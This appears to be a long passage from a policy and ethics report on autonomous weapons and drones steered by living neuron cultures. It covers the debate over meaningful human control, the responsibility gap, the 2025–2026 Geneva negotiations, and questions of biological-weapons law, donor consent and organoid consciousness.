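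The consequences of a mistake also differ. A bomb that a dog misses can kill people, but without the dog the searchers might well have missed it too. After a dog's false alert, someone opens a suitcase and finds clothes, whereas an armed drone that made the same mistake would blow up the suitcase and anyone beside it. A certificate like a dog's could therefore be a reasonable basis for using a neural culture to search, as long as a person checked what it found before anyone attacked.

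## What do states and others mean by meaningful human control?

Governments broadly agree that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, but they have argued since 2014 about what that control consists of. In most versions of "meaningful human control", a person has to understand the weapon, limit where and for how long it searches for targets, be able to stop it, and answer for the result. The main dispute is whether this requires anything beyond the existing laws of war. In November 2026 the negotiating countries gave themselves two more years to write rules, and left open whether the rules would be binding.

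### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase in 2013, when it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. Almost everyone rejects a weapon that kills with no human control, but it is hardly better if a person presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him, with no idea what he is shooting at. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out that kind of control. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 came close to having only that kind of control.

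The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over. Delegations could support the phrase without agreeing on what it meant, which helped it spread but made it a poor basis for a rule.

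Diplomats later moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes debates over what that phrase meant in September 2025. Campaigners noticed that the new phrase omits "meaningful". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a panel discussion at the September 2026 talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

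### What control usually includes

The advocacy group Article 36 originally asked for three things: enough information about the target and its surroundings, a deliberate human act to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Roff and Moyes added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should be able to intervene in time. Later lists mostly contain the same items, arranged differently.

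The operator needs to understand what the weapon will treat as a target, what commonly fools it, and what is in the area where she is sending it. Her knowledge of the area goes out of date quickly, so most proposals also limit where and for how long the weapon can operate.

Suppose a commander checks an area and finds no civilian vehicles, but one arrives every two hours on average, at random times. The chance that none has arrived after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/2). After a five-minute search, it is 96 percent. After nine hours, the endurance of the Harop munition, it is about 1 percent. Even if the weapon worked perfectly throughout, she would have lost control of what it might hit. If traffic is similar everywhere, doubling the area lowers this chance as much as doubling the time.

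The *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 negotiating draft of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), lists limits on the types of target, the duration and geographical area of a weapon's operation, and the number of attacks it can make by itself. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) records similar limits in the group's earlier conclusions.

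The ability to intervene requires a working link, a clear enough picture to judge the situation, and time to think. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each requests approval every two minutes, she can technically refuse any request, but she has an average of only six seconds to consider each one. The December draft calls for people to be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" for the weapon to be able to destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a drone that has lost its radio link could comply by carrying a timer that destroys or disables it.

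Accountability means that a person or a state answers for what happened. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international campaign for a treaty, argues that this is possible only if people have meaningful control. On that view, accountability is a result of control as well as one of its parts, and an army can't make up for weak control by naming an officer as responsible.

The other components can partly substitute for each other. A commander who can't recall a weapon might compensate by limiting it to a smaller area and a shorter flight. But no government has proposed a common standard for these trade-offs, such as how much larger an area a reliable radio link would justify, so two armies could follow the same list and accept very different risks.

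### Responding to reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what these measures are for. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has made her own. For machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

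Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a supply truck but has an overriding reason to spare ambulances. Her drone meets this requirement only if it would have held its fire had the truck been an ambulance. A film of a successful strike on the truck can't establish this, because it doesn't show what the drone would have done to an ambulance.

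Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who helped design or use the weapon, understood what it could do, and accepted that others could hold her responsible. She need not be in control at the moment of the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but we still blame him because he was sober when he decided to drink and drive.

Under the two conditions, having a person at the trigger does not guarantee control. In the Patriot case, a crew member decided to fire, but once the Tornado's identification had broken down, the system failed to respond to the reason everyone involved had to spare coalition aircraft. The system also probably failed the tracing condition, unless someone in the chain understood how poor the computer's classification rule was. A weapon with nobody watching could, in principle, meet both conditions better than the Patriot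 did.

The theory doesn't settle which reasons should count when the people involved have conflicting ones, as when a commander wants speed and her government wants as few civilian deaths as possible. Calling some reasons "relevant" assumes an answer to that question. Tracking also comes in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no numerical threshold.

The tracing condition is hard to apply when different people hold different parts of the relevant knowledge. An engineer may know that recognition software fails in smoke, and a commander may know that a village is burning, while neither knows both. If the condition requires one person to understand everything relevant, many modern weapons fail it, but if several people can each hold part of that understanding, a weapon might pass even though nobody saw the danger. The theory is probably more useful for exposing false claims of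 human control than for certifying that control is real.

### Who answers for a wrong attack?

Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot had done this, we could put the pilot on trial. Sparrow thinks a war is fought justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.

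Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, but they may have warned the army about the machine's limits. If it learns from experience, they also can't foresee its choices, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander gave the order to launch, but the more autonomous the machine is, the less her order determines what it does. Blaming the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer punishment. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong. He compares it to sending child soldiers into battle, since they act for themselves but we can't hold them fully responsible.

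The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, whether or not she could predict the particular mistake. We blame someone who fires a rifle at random into a crowded square, even though he can't predict whom the bullet will hit. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) compares weapons to other engineered products, where whoever decides what failure rate is tolerable is responsible for setting it too high. *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) divides responsibility among the commanders and officials who decide where a machine may operate and under what limits.

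These replies are strong when the army knows the failure rate. An officer who launches drones knowing that 1 percent will attack the wrong thing has accepted those attacks, and it is fair to ask her why. The replies are weaker when nobody could have known the rate, though one can still blame her for launching a weapon whose failure rate she didn't know.

The remaining case is an attack that kills a family although everyone was careful and nobody is to blame. The same can happen when the guidance on an ordinary bomb fails, and few people think that makes all guided bombs immoral. Sparrow's argument requires a machine that makes its own choices in a much stronger sense than a bomb with a steering fault does, and no existing weapon is close to that. The argument is therefore less convincing against present weapons than its popularity suggests.

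The law has a related gap. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and in some courts recklessness, so a malfunction may leave nobody to convict. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but a drone can't commit a crime. The state may still owe compensation. A March 2026 Reuters report, carried by ThePrint, says that Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient, while other governments want new rules because the law places duties on states and individuals, not machines.

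An army could close the gap in responsibility too easily by blaming whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. An officer with six seconds for each decision could easily end up in that position. A rule that "a human is always responsible" would let the army blame her even if she had no real control.

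### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might behave better than soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that soldiers should treat civilians with dignity and respect. A robot doesn't panic or take revenge, and it needn't shoot first to save itself, so it could hold fire until the target was confirmed. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government listed other possible benefits, such as munitions that disable themselves and better information about where civilians are.

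Much of this doesn't require a machine to choose targets. A remotely piloted drone also has no crew to protect, so its pilot can wait. A bomb can disable itself after an hour whether a person or a computer aimed it. The part of Arkin's case that does depend on autonomy is his claim that software could distinguish civilians from fighters at least as well as people can in the same conditions. He supports that claim with a research programme but no battlefield results.

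Still, the possibility challenges Sparrow's argument. Suppose human pilots hit the wrong target in 3 percent of attacks and an autonomous drone does so in 1 percent. Over 1,000 attacks, using pilots would mean 30 wrong attacks instead of 10, though there would be someone to blame for all 30. Few people living near the targets would choose the pilots. A defender of Sparrow could answer that pilots who expect blame take more care, and that an army freed from blame might use its drones more often or in worse places. The 1 percent error rate would then apply to many more attacks. These figures are invented, and there are no good public data to replace them.

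### The Red Cross and the campaigners

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. It wanted to restrict other autonomous weapons to certain kinds of target and situation, limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and ensure that a person could step in.

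The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to forbid weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording very close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. Unlike a tank, which remains a military object for as long as it exists, a soldier stops being a lawful target the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and the weapon would have to detect this.

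For similar reasons, the ICRC would allow these weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to its normal route. The bus stops being a lawful target when it returns to civilian use, but it still looks the same to a sensor.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply than the ban on targeting people. Every weapon is unpredictable to some extent, and the ICRC sets no failure rate above which one becomes unacceptable. Its test also concerns a weapon's effects in a particular setting, so a drone that passes the test over an empty sea might fail it over a town. That is sensible, but it means a ban on "unpredictable weapons" would in practice often prohibit certain uses of a weapon rather than the weapon itself.

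Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil-society groups, takes nearly the same position. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to regulate the others. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) also demands that the draft's measures on testing, training and legal review be binding, rather than things that states "should" do.

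### What the military powers prefer

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording of Directive 3000.09. In another 2018 paper for the talks, the US government defended this choice with the example of an operator who controls every function of a weapon but approves each strike by reflex, and so exercises hardly any judgment. Article 36 uses the same kind of example, its button-presser, to argue that control must be meaningful, whereas the US government concludes that control is the wrong thing to ask for.

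The American version has the advantage of covering ship defences that may have to shoot down a missile faster than anyone can approve the shot. The captain can still exercise judgment by deciding when to switch the system on and which directions it may fire in. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and each government would decide for itself what qualifies. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on this point at the September 2026 talks, and that the United States and Russia both favoured national guidelines over a binding treaty.

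Russia agrees that human control is important and would leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. These remarks come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Russia's definition of autonomous weapons, in earlier papers for the talks, covered fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance". Read strictly, this definition might exclude even the radar-hunting Harpy.

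India told the same meeting that the group's conclusions were a strong and balanced foundation. It wanted more structured discussion, no obstacles to legitimate research, and no stigma on new technology. Israel, which makes the Harpy and the Harop, has long urged other governments to keep an open mind about the benefits of such weapons, and it opposes a new treaty. According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the delegate of Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, said for the record that the agreed words "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

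China divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In a 2022 paper, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and evolves. By "evolves", China means that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what humans expect. No other major military power has singled out learning in this way.

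But China appears to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. Almost no army would want a weapon that it could never call off, so a ban on this basis would prohibit very little. It would not cover a weapon that evolved beyond anyone's expectations, as long as the weapon had a working off switch. If any one feature were enough, China's position would be among the strictest on weapons that learn. China has an interest in the narrow reading because it could then support a ban while continuing its own arms programme.

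### How the negotiating text shrank

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, including 30 days of formal meetings on successive drafts. The December 2025 draft uses the usual definition of autonomous weapons, which is that they can select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. It adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person described the target in advance.

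On the last day, in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the final definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified and a class of targets within which the weapon decides what to hit. A weapon sent against a class remains autonomous. This distinction helps with the case of the swarm sent against a tank formation, but it doesn't settle when scattered tanks stop being a formation.

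Two provisions in the December draft bear on unpredictability. One forbids the use of a weapon if its effects can't be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the other, states should ensure that the weapon can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The meaning of "mission parameters" is unclear. The permitted area and the list of targets clearly count, but how accurately a drone recognises those targets might not, although a gradual change in that accuracy could lead to just as many wrong attacks.

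Language on predictability was dropped from the draft and later restored. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that in January some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. One delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems. By July the draft again included requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and in August the ICRC urged states to keep them.

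They were removed or weakened in the final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows in den Bosch presenting a revised draft on 3 September. He had removed a paragraph that, as Austria noted, dealt with manufacturing, because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty. He had also softened a requirement that people understand the weapon. Because understanding is difficult to ensure, the new wording required only that the weapon "can be understood". A weapon with a good manual might meet that requirement even if its operators had never read it.

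The group adopted its report by consensus after negotiating past its 4 September deadline. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that, partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States, the group removed all four terms the ICRC wanted to keep, the references to design and development, and the mention of ethics. According to Human Rights Watch, the text still includes the definition, an affirmation that legal compliance requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on weapons that can't comply.

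The lack of an explicit predictability requirement is a serious loss, but a commander still can't lawfully attack with a weapon if she has no idea what it will strike. An explicit requirement would have obliged a state to show that a weapon was predictable before it was used in war, and it would have given critics something definite to check.

Governments have not yet settled how to deal with self-modification, the most important question for any weapon that keeps learning. At the preparatory meeting a week later, France said the subjects that were missing or needed more work included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The United States also said the group had lacked time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

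### The vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five that voted against. The newspaper attributes the vote to the General Assembly, but the ICRC says it took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all member states. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts some weeks later, and its resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate.

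The Convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. By September, 76 states, including 70 of the Convention's 128 members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, according to Human Rights Watch. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) notes that Brazil had spoken for only 42 states a year earlier.

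The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

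Early on 21 November, the members agreed on a compromise. A group of governmental experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that governments would write the text first and then decide whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture.

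This goes further than the previous mandate, which only let the experts formulate "elements" of a possible instrument, but falls short of the binding agreement that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and repeated its demand for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had expected that the experts might fail to agree and that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The experts did agree, but she was right about the delay in negotiations.

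Postponing the decision on legal form may have been the only way to get agreement, but it also affects the drafting. Governments will argue more over wording if they expect a binding treaty, as the dispute about "shall" showed, and can concede more if they expect a voluntary code. For two years, the negotiators won't know whether they are writing a treaty or a code.

Supporters of a ban could also write their own treaty outside the Convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons in full, without the consent of Russia or the United States. South Africa, India and South Korea warned the preparatory meeting against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the five that voted against negotiating are unlikely to join.

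## Would a living processor meet these standards, and what further objections does it raise?

An unarmed drone that sniffs out explosives would meet almost every standard, because most of them apply only to weapons. An armed drone could meet them if a person approved each attack and tested electronics carried it out. A drone whose neural culture helped choose the target would fail, and it would still fail some of the requirements if a silicon chip replaced the culture.

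One way to separate the causes is to imagine replacing the culture with an artificial network with fixed weights that is right equally often. The tissue causes any failing that would disappear, while the weapon's autonomy or its reliance on smell causes any that would remain.

### A drone that only searches

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Geneva talks cover an unarmed drone. Its neural culture might drift or lose its training, but the usual result would be a wasted flight.

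The laws of war matter once a commander uses the drone's alerts to decide what to bomb. Additional Protocol I requires her to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Suppose she thinks a building has a 1 percent chance of being a bomb workshop, and the drone alerts at 90 percent of workshops and 10 percent of other buildings. After an alert, the chance is only about 8 percent. If a second drone made its mistakes independently, its alert would raise the chance to 45 percent. But if both drones were smelling fertiliser, the second alert would add nothing, so she would do better to seek another kind of evidence, such as photographs.

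A frozen chip with the same error rates would leave her in the same position. The tissue adds the risk that those rates are out of date. If the false-alarm rate had drifted from 10 to 30 percent since the last test, the chance after one alert would be about 3 percent, and she could not know this from the alert. A test certificate that expired quickly would solve most of this problem.

### A person picks the target

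Now suppose the drone carries a warhead. An operator has identified a particular workshop, and the culture steers the drone for the last 50 metres by following the workshop's vapour. The operator knows what she is attacking and is accountable for the decision, and a runtime monitor can limit the area and time in which the drone operates. But the drone may not hit the building she chose.

The law tolerates weapons that sometimes miss, but a commander has to take the likely misses into account. Gunners describe accuracy by the "circular error probable", the radius *c* of a circle around the target within which half the shots land. If the misses follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance of landing more than *r* metres away is

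2^(−*r*²/*c*²)

Suppose a family lives 40 metres from the workshop. If *c* is 10 metres, the drone has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of landing at least that far off. If drift doubles *c* to 20 metres, the chance is 1 in 16. Most of those misses would go in some other direction, but a commander relying on last week's figure would still underestimate the danger by a factor of about 4,000. This problem comes from the tissue. A frozen network might be just as inaccurate on average, but in the same conditions its accuracy would stay where the testers had measured it.

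It would be safer for the drone to stop at the source and send the operator a picture. If she approved the attack, a tested autopilot would fly it. She could refuse if the culture had led the drone to the wrong building. The system would spare an ambulance because she would refuse to attack it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires. The drawback is that the drone could not attack without a radio link.

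### The culture helps pick the target

If the drone instead searches a square kilometre and attacks the strongest source of a chosen vapour, it is an autonomous weapon. A monitor can keep it inside its area and time limit, but the operator doesn't know which source it will strike, whether the processor is living or a frozen chip.

The vapour might come from a person, such as a farmer who has spread fertiliser or a soldier who has just surrendered and has explosive residue on his clothes. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that a person's presence can trigger, and this drone could be one of them regardless of what steers it.

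The tissue makes matters worse because its failure rate goes out of date, and because nobody can rerun the decision after a wrong attack to find out who should have foreseen it. An officer who launched a culture with an expired certificate would clearly be to blame, but blame would be harder to assign if the certificate was valid and the culture's behavior had drifted anyway.

The December 2025 draft limits self-modification, "including through real-time machine learning". The word "including" makes machine learning only one example, so a lawyer would have a weak case for exempting a neuron culture on the grounds that neurons are not a machine and drift is not learning.

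| Requirement | Culture only searches | Culture searches, person approves attack | Culture helps choose target | Frozen chip helps choose target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows what the drone will attack | No attack | Met | Fails | Fails |
| Area and time have limits | Met | Met, with a monitor | Met, with a monitor | Met, with a monitor |
| Someone can step in | Little need | Met; no link, no attack | Only while the link works | Only while the link works |
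| The failure rate is known and current | Needs frequent tests | Needs frequent tests, but the operator can refuse | Fails on present evidence | Possible after long testing |
| Someone can answer for the result | Met | Met | Doubtful | Easier, because engineers can rerun the decision |

### Does a living processor need its own rule?

One view is that the existing rules already cover living processors. The definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on what the computer is made of, and Article 36 requires a review of any new weapon. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones. Under that law, a commander could hardly justify sending the target-choosing drone near civilians. A special rule might even do harm if governments took it to mean that anything it left out was allowed.

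The opposite view is that a system nobody can freeze or copy needs its own rule. Present procedures are mostly based on the assumptions that a weapon stays as it was tested until somebody modifies it, and that one test programme can cover every copy. Neither is true of a living culture. Supporters could also reject the complaint that it is too early for such a rule, since governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

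But the laser ban targets an injury, permanent blindness, whereas "cannot be frozen or copied" describes a component. It also describes much ordinary military equipment. Gun barrels wear with every shot, and propellant deteriorates in storage. Armies measure the barrels, test samples from each lot of ammunition, and withdraw whatever has worn or aged too far. This works because engineers know roughly how fast propellant ages, but they have no such figure for a neural culture on a drone.

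It would therefore be better to regulate any component that can change by itself than to regulate "living" processors. A rule about living processors would cover a culture that turned out to be stable but not a silicon chip that learned in flight and kept no backups. Under the broader rule, testers would certify each unit, as examiners do with sniffer dogs, and the certificate would last only for as long as the makers had shown that the unit stayed within set limits. If nobody knew how long that was, the army could not use the component to steer or aim a weapon.

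Without mentioning neurons, this rule would today ground every armed drone that relied on a culture for either job, and it would permit more as the evidence improved. So existing law covers living processors, but the procedures for applying it have a gap. The experts who now have two years to write an instrument could fill that gap, since the review of modified weapons is already among the issues they have yet to settle.

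### What work on military neurotechnology covers

The UN institute's primer on military neurotechnology, by Mantellassi and Madziwa, covers devices that read, alter or connect to a person's nervous system, but does not discuss neural cultures. Their main concern about human control is that a soldier linked to an AI system may be unable to tell its suggestions from her own thoughts. A culture creates almost the opposite difficulty, because its neurons contribute to a decision but belong to nobody who could explain it.

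Their survey of possible forums is still useful. They suggest that brain interfaces used to control weapons may need to be discussed in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Chatham House's *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (2019) had already raised the question of whether the subject needed its own forum or could be included in those talks. The answer is simpler for cultures, because an armed drone that picks its own targets already belongs in the talks.

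Mantellassi and Madziwa expect export controls to become relevant soonest, and report that the US Commerce Department has asked industry about controls on brain–computer interfaces. Controls on cultures might slow the weapon more than the research behind it. Researchers in Dresden have run experiments on neurons in Melbourne over the internet, so knowledge of how to use a culture can cross a border without any shipment. But a drone with a culture on board needs the physical cells and electrode array, which have to pass through customs.

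### Is it a biological weapon?

The Biological Weapons Convention would be a much stronger restriction if it applied, because it bans a whole class of weapons. Members may not develop or keep "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also may not have weapons designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

Read very literally, this might cover a living processor, because neurons are biological, the treaty doesn't define "agent", and a culture grown to guide a bomb has no peaceful purpose. Mantellassi and Madziwa stress how broad the treaty is. They read the biological and chemical conventions as covering anything that uses toxicity to affect life processes or that lacks a peaceful, protective or preventive justification.

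The literal reading is too broad, though, because it would also make a cavalry horse a biological weapon. The treaty grew out of efforts to stop armies from spreading disease and poison, whereas a neuron-guided bomb would kill by explosion. Members' behaviour also supports a narrower reading. The US Navy was training dolphins and sea lions to work with mines before the treaty took effect in 1975, and other members do not seem to have treated the animals as prohibited agents.

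The convention therefore probably doesn't apply to cells that only compute. A drone carrying anthrax would be a biological weapon with or without the neurons. The drone's sense of smell doesn't raise a problem either, because DARPA lists stand-ins for chemical weapons among the odorants it might detect, and detection is a protective purpose.

Interpreting the treaty to cover living processors would be a mistake, though campaigners might still want this because its ban is already in force. If cells used for computing counted as "agents", a government could accuse a rival's ordinary stem-cell laboratory of weapons work, and the treaty has no inspectorate to settle the matter.

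### Did the donors agree?

Human neurons for a culture usually come from donated cells. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* describes the common practice of "broad consent", in which people who give cells for one study also agree to possible future ones. According to Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), which Stanford Law School republished, many researchers use stem-cell lines from donors who gave this kind of consent. Patel and colleagues see a possible problem if donors never learned that their cells might be used to study organoid intelligence. Use in a weapon makes this problem more serious, because a donor who would happily let her cells be used to play Pong might refuse to let them guide a bomb.

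A donor who agreed to future research has probably agreed to a DARPA experiment, unless the form excluded military funding. But an armed drone that an army buys from a factory is not research, and it would be hard to argue that she agreed to that.

Britain's main law on human tissue, the Human Tissue Act 2004, does not cover neural organoids, which Parliament had no reason to foresee. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural Organoids Ethical and Governance considerations* explains that the Act does not extend to anything made from human cells outside the body.

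The obvious reply is to ask donors directly, and one willing donor could supply an army's whole programme. Stem cells multiply in the dish, and 30 doublings turn one cell into about a billion. Ignoring losses, that is enough for more than 5,000 cultures of 200,000 neurons each.

Consent might still be doubtful if the donor was a soldier and the request came from a superior. Mantellassi and Madziwa likewise question whether soldiers can refuse brain enhancements. A donor who changed her mind could ask the army to destroy the frozen vials, but she couldn't take back cells that had already flown in a drone.

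DARPA's conditions may make it harder to ask donors for consent. The solicitation excludes research on human subjects, and under US rules, taking cells from new donors for a study usually counts as such research. Teams that want human neurons would then have to use existing cell lines, whose donors are the least likely to have known that their cells could be used in a drone.

### Could a culture feel anything?

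In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu (2020) consider it plausible that brain organoids could one day become conscious. If they did, how people treated them would matter morally. *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology* reports the prevailing view that they are not yet conscious.

The usual reply is that current cultures are too simple. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, told Undark that organoids "aren't big enough" to be brains and, more importantly, lack the right architecture. The article compares calling an organoid a brain to calling a broom closet a skyscraper.

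The point about size is the weaker one. DARPA based its energy target on a culture of 2 million neurons, about twice as many as a honeybee has, and some biologists think bees have simple feelings. The point about architecture is stronger, since a bee's neurons form an organised brain attached to a body. But DARPA wants to improve the architecture, and its solicitation suggests building organoids with circuits for memory, reward and learning, modelled on regions of natural brains. If a processor learned well because it had a working reward circuit, it would be much harder to dismiss as too simple. The reply is convincing for today's cultures, but it will weaken if the programme succeeds.

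Under some theories, putting a culture in a loop with its surroundings also bears on whether it is conscious. Patel and colleagues discuss integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness arises from complex, integrated information processing. Under that theory, an organoid that forms memories or responds to its environment might have a primitive kind of consciousness. They add that the theory is far from universally accepted.

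Age may matter too. Undark reports that organoids older than nine months show some features that brain cells usually develop after birth. Cultures in weapons would probably be younger, since the CL1 keeps neurons alive for up to six months.

An attack would destroy the culture, and an army that replaced 1,000 cultures a week would discard 52,000 a year. If each could suffer even slightly, the total suffering might be significant. But the people near the explosion have a far stronger claim to concern, and nobody doubts that they can suffer. The possibility that cultures have experiences is a good reason for laboratories to be careful about which kinds they build, but it is not the main reason to keep cultures out of weapons.

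### Trust in medical research

Medicine has more at stake in organoids than the military does. Undark reports that the US Food and Drug Administration said in April 2025 that it would promote organoids as an alternative to animals in drug-safety tests. That September, the National Institutes of Health committed $87 million to a centre for standardising organoid research, more than twice the budget for the first two phases of O-Circuit. This work on human organoids depends on people's willingness to donate cells.

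Secret security work has damaged trust in medicine before. The CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover while hunting for Osama bin Laden. After this became public, some parents refused vaccines for their children, and in 2014 the White House promised that the agency would not use vaccination programmes in this way again. The comparison is imperfect because the CIA deceived the people it was dealing with. Using donors' cells in weapons might do little damage to trust if donors learned about it from a consent form and could say no, but it could do a lot if they learned about it from a newspaper.

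Military involvement in medicine doesn't always put people off. Mantellassi and Madziwa point out that armed forces also want neurotechnology to treat lost limbs, brain injuries and post-traumatic stress. A tissue bank could accept this medical work and still promise that no donor's cells would go into a weapon.

Few people in the field seem to have written about weapons, so it is hard to say what they think about them. Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024), in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, list moral status, human–animal chimeras, informed consent and oversight among the ethical and legal issues, but not weapons. ScienceAlert observes that most bioethics frameworks treat brain organoids as biomedical tools rather than parts of a computer. Organoid researchers do worry about their reputation, but Lifeboat Foundation's *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about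 biocomputing could backfire* attributes that worry to hype.

People who write about neurotechnology and drones usually don't mean living processors. Jolivet (2025), for example, expects brain–machine interfaces to be essential for land-based military drones in *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare*. An interviewer for the technology site New Atlas brought up DishBrain's military funding with Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs. The site also reports that the company has worked with some of its early critics on an ethics framework. If Cortical Labs has a public policy on weapons, it is not well known.

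This silence is not evidence of approval or opposition, since many researchers may think an armed version is too remote to discuss. There is also no obvious body to start the discussion. Greely helped organise a conference in November 2025, partly about who should oversee organoid research. In the article that Stanford Law School republished, he says most people there seemed to want something "looking at this field", but did not agree on what that meant.

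### Using animal cells instead

Using rat, mouse or insect neurons would remove the problem of donor consent, and DARPA accepts all three. It would also give people less reason to stop donating cells to medicine. But the published demonstrations of learning used human or rodent neurons, so a team that chose insect neurons would have less published work to build on.

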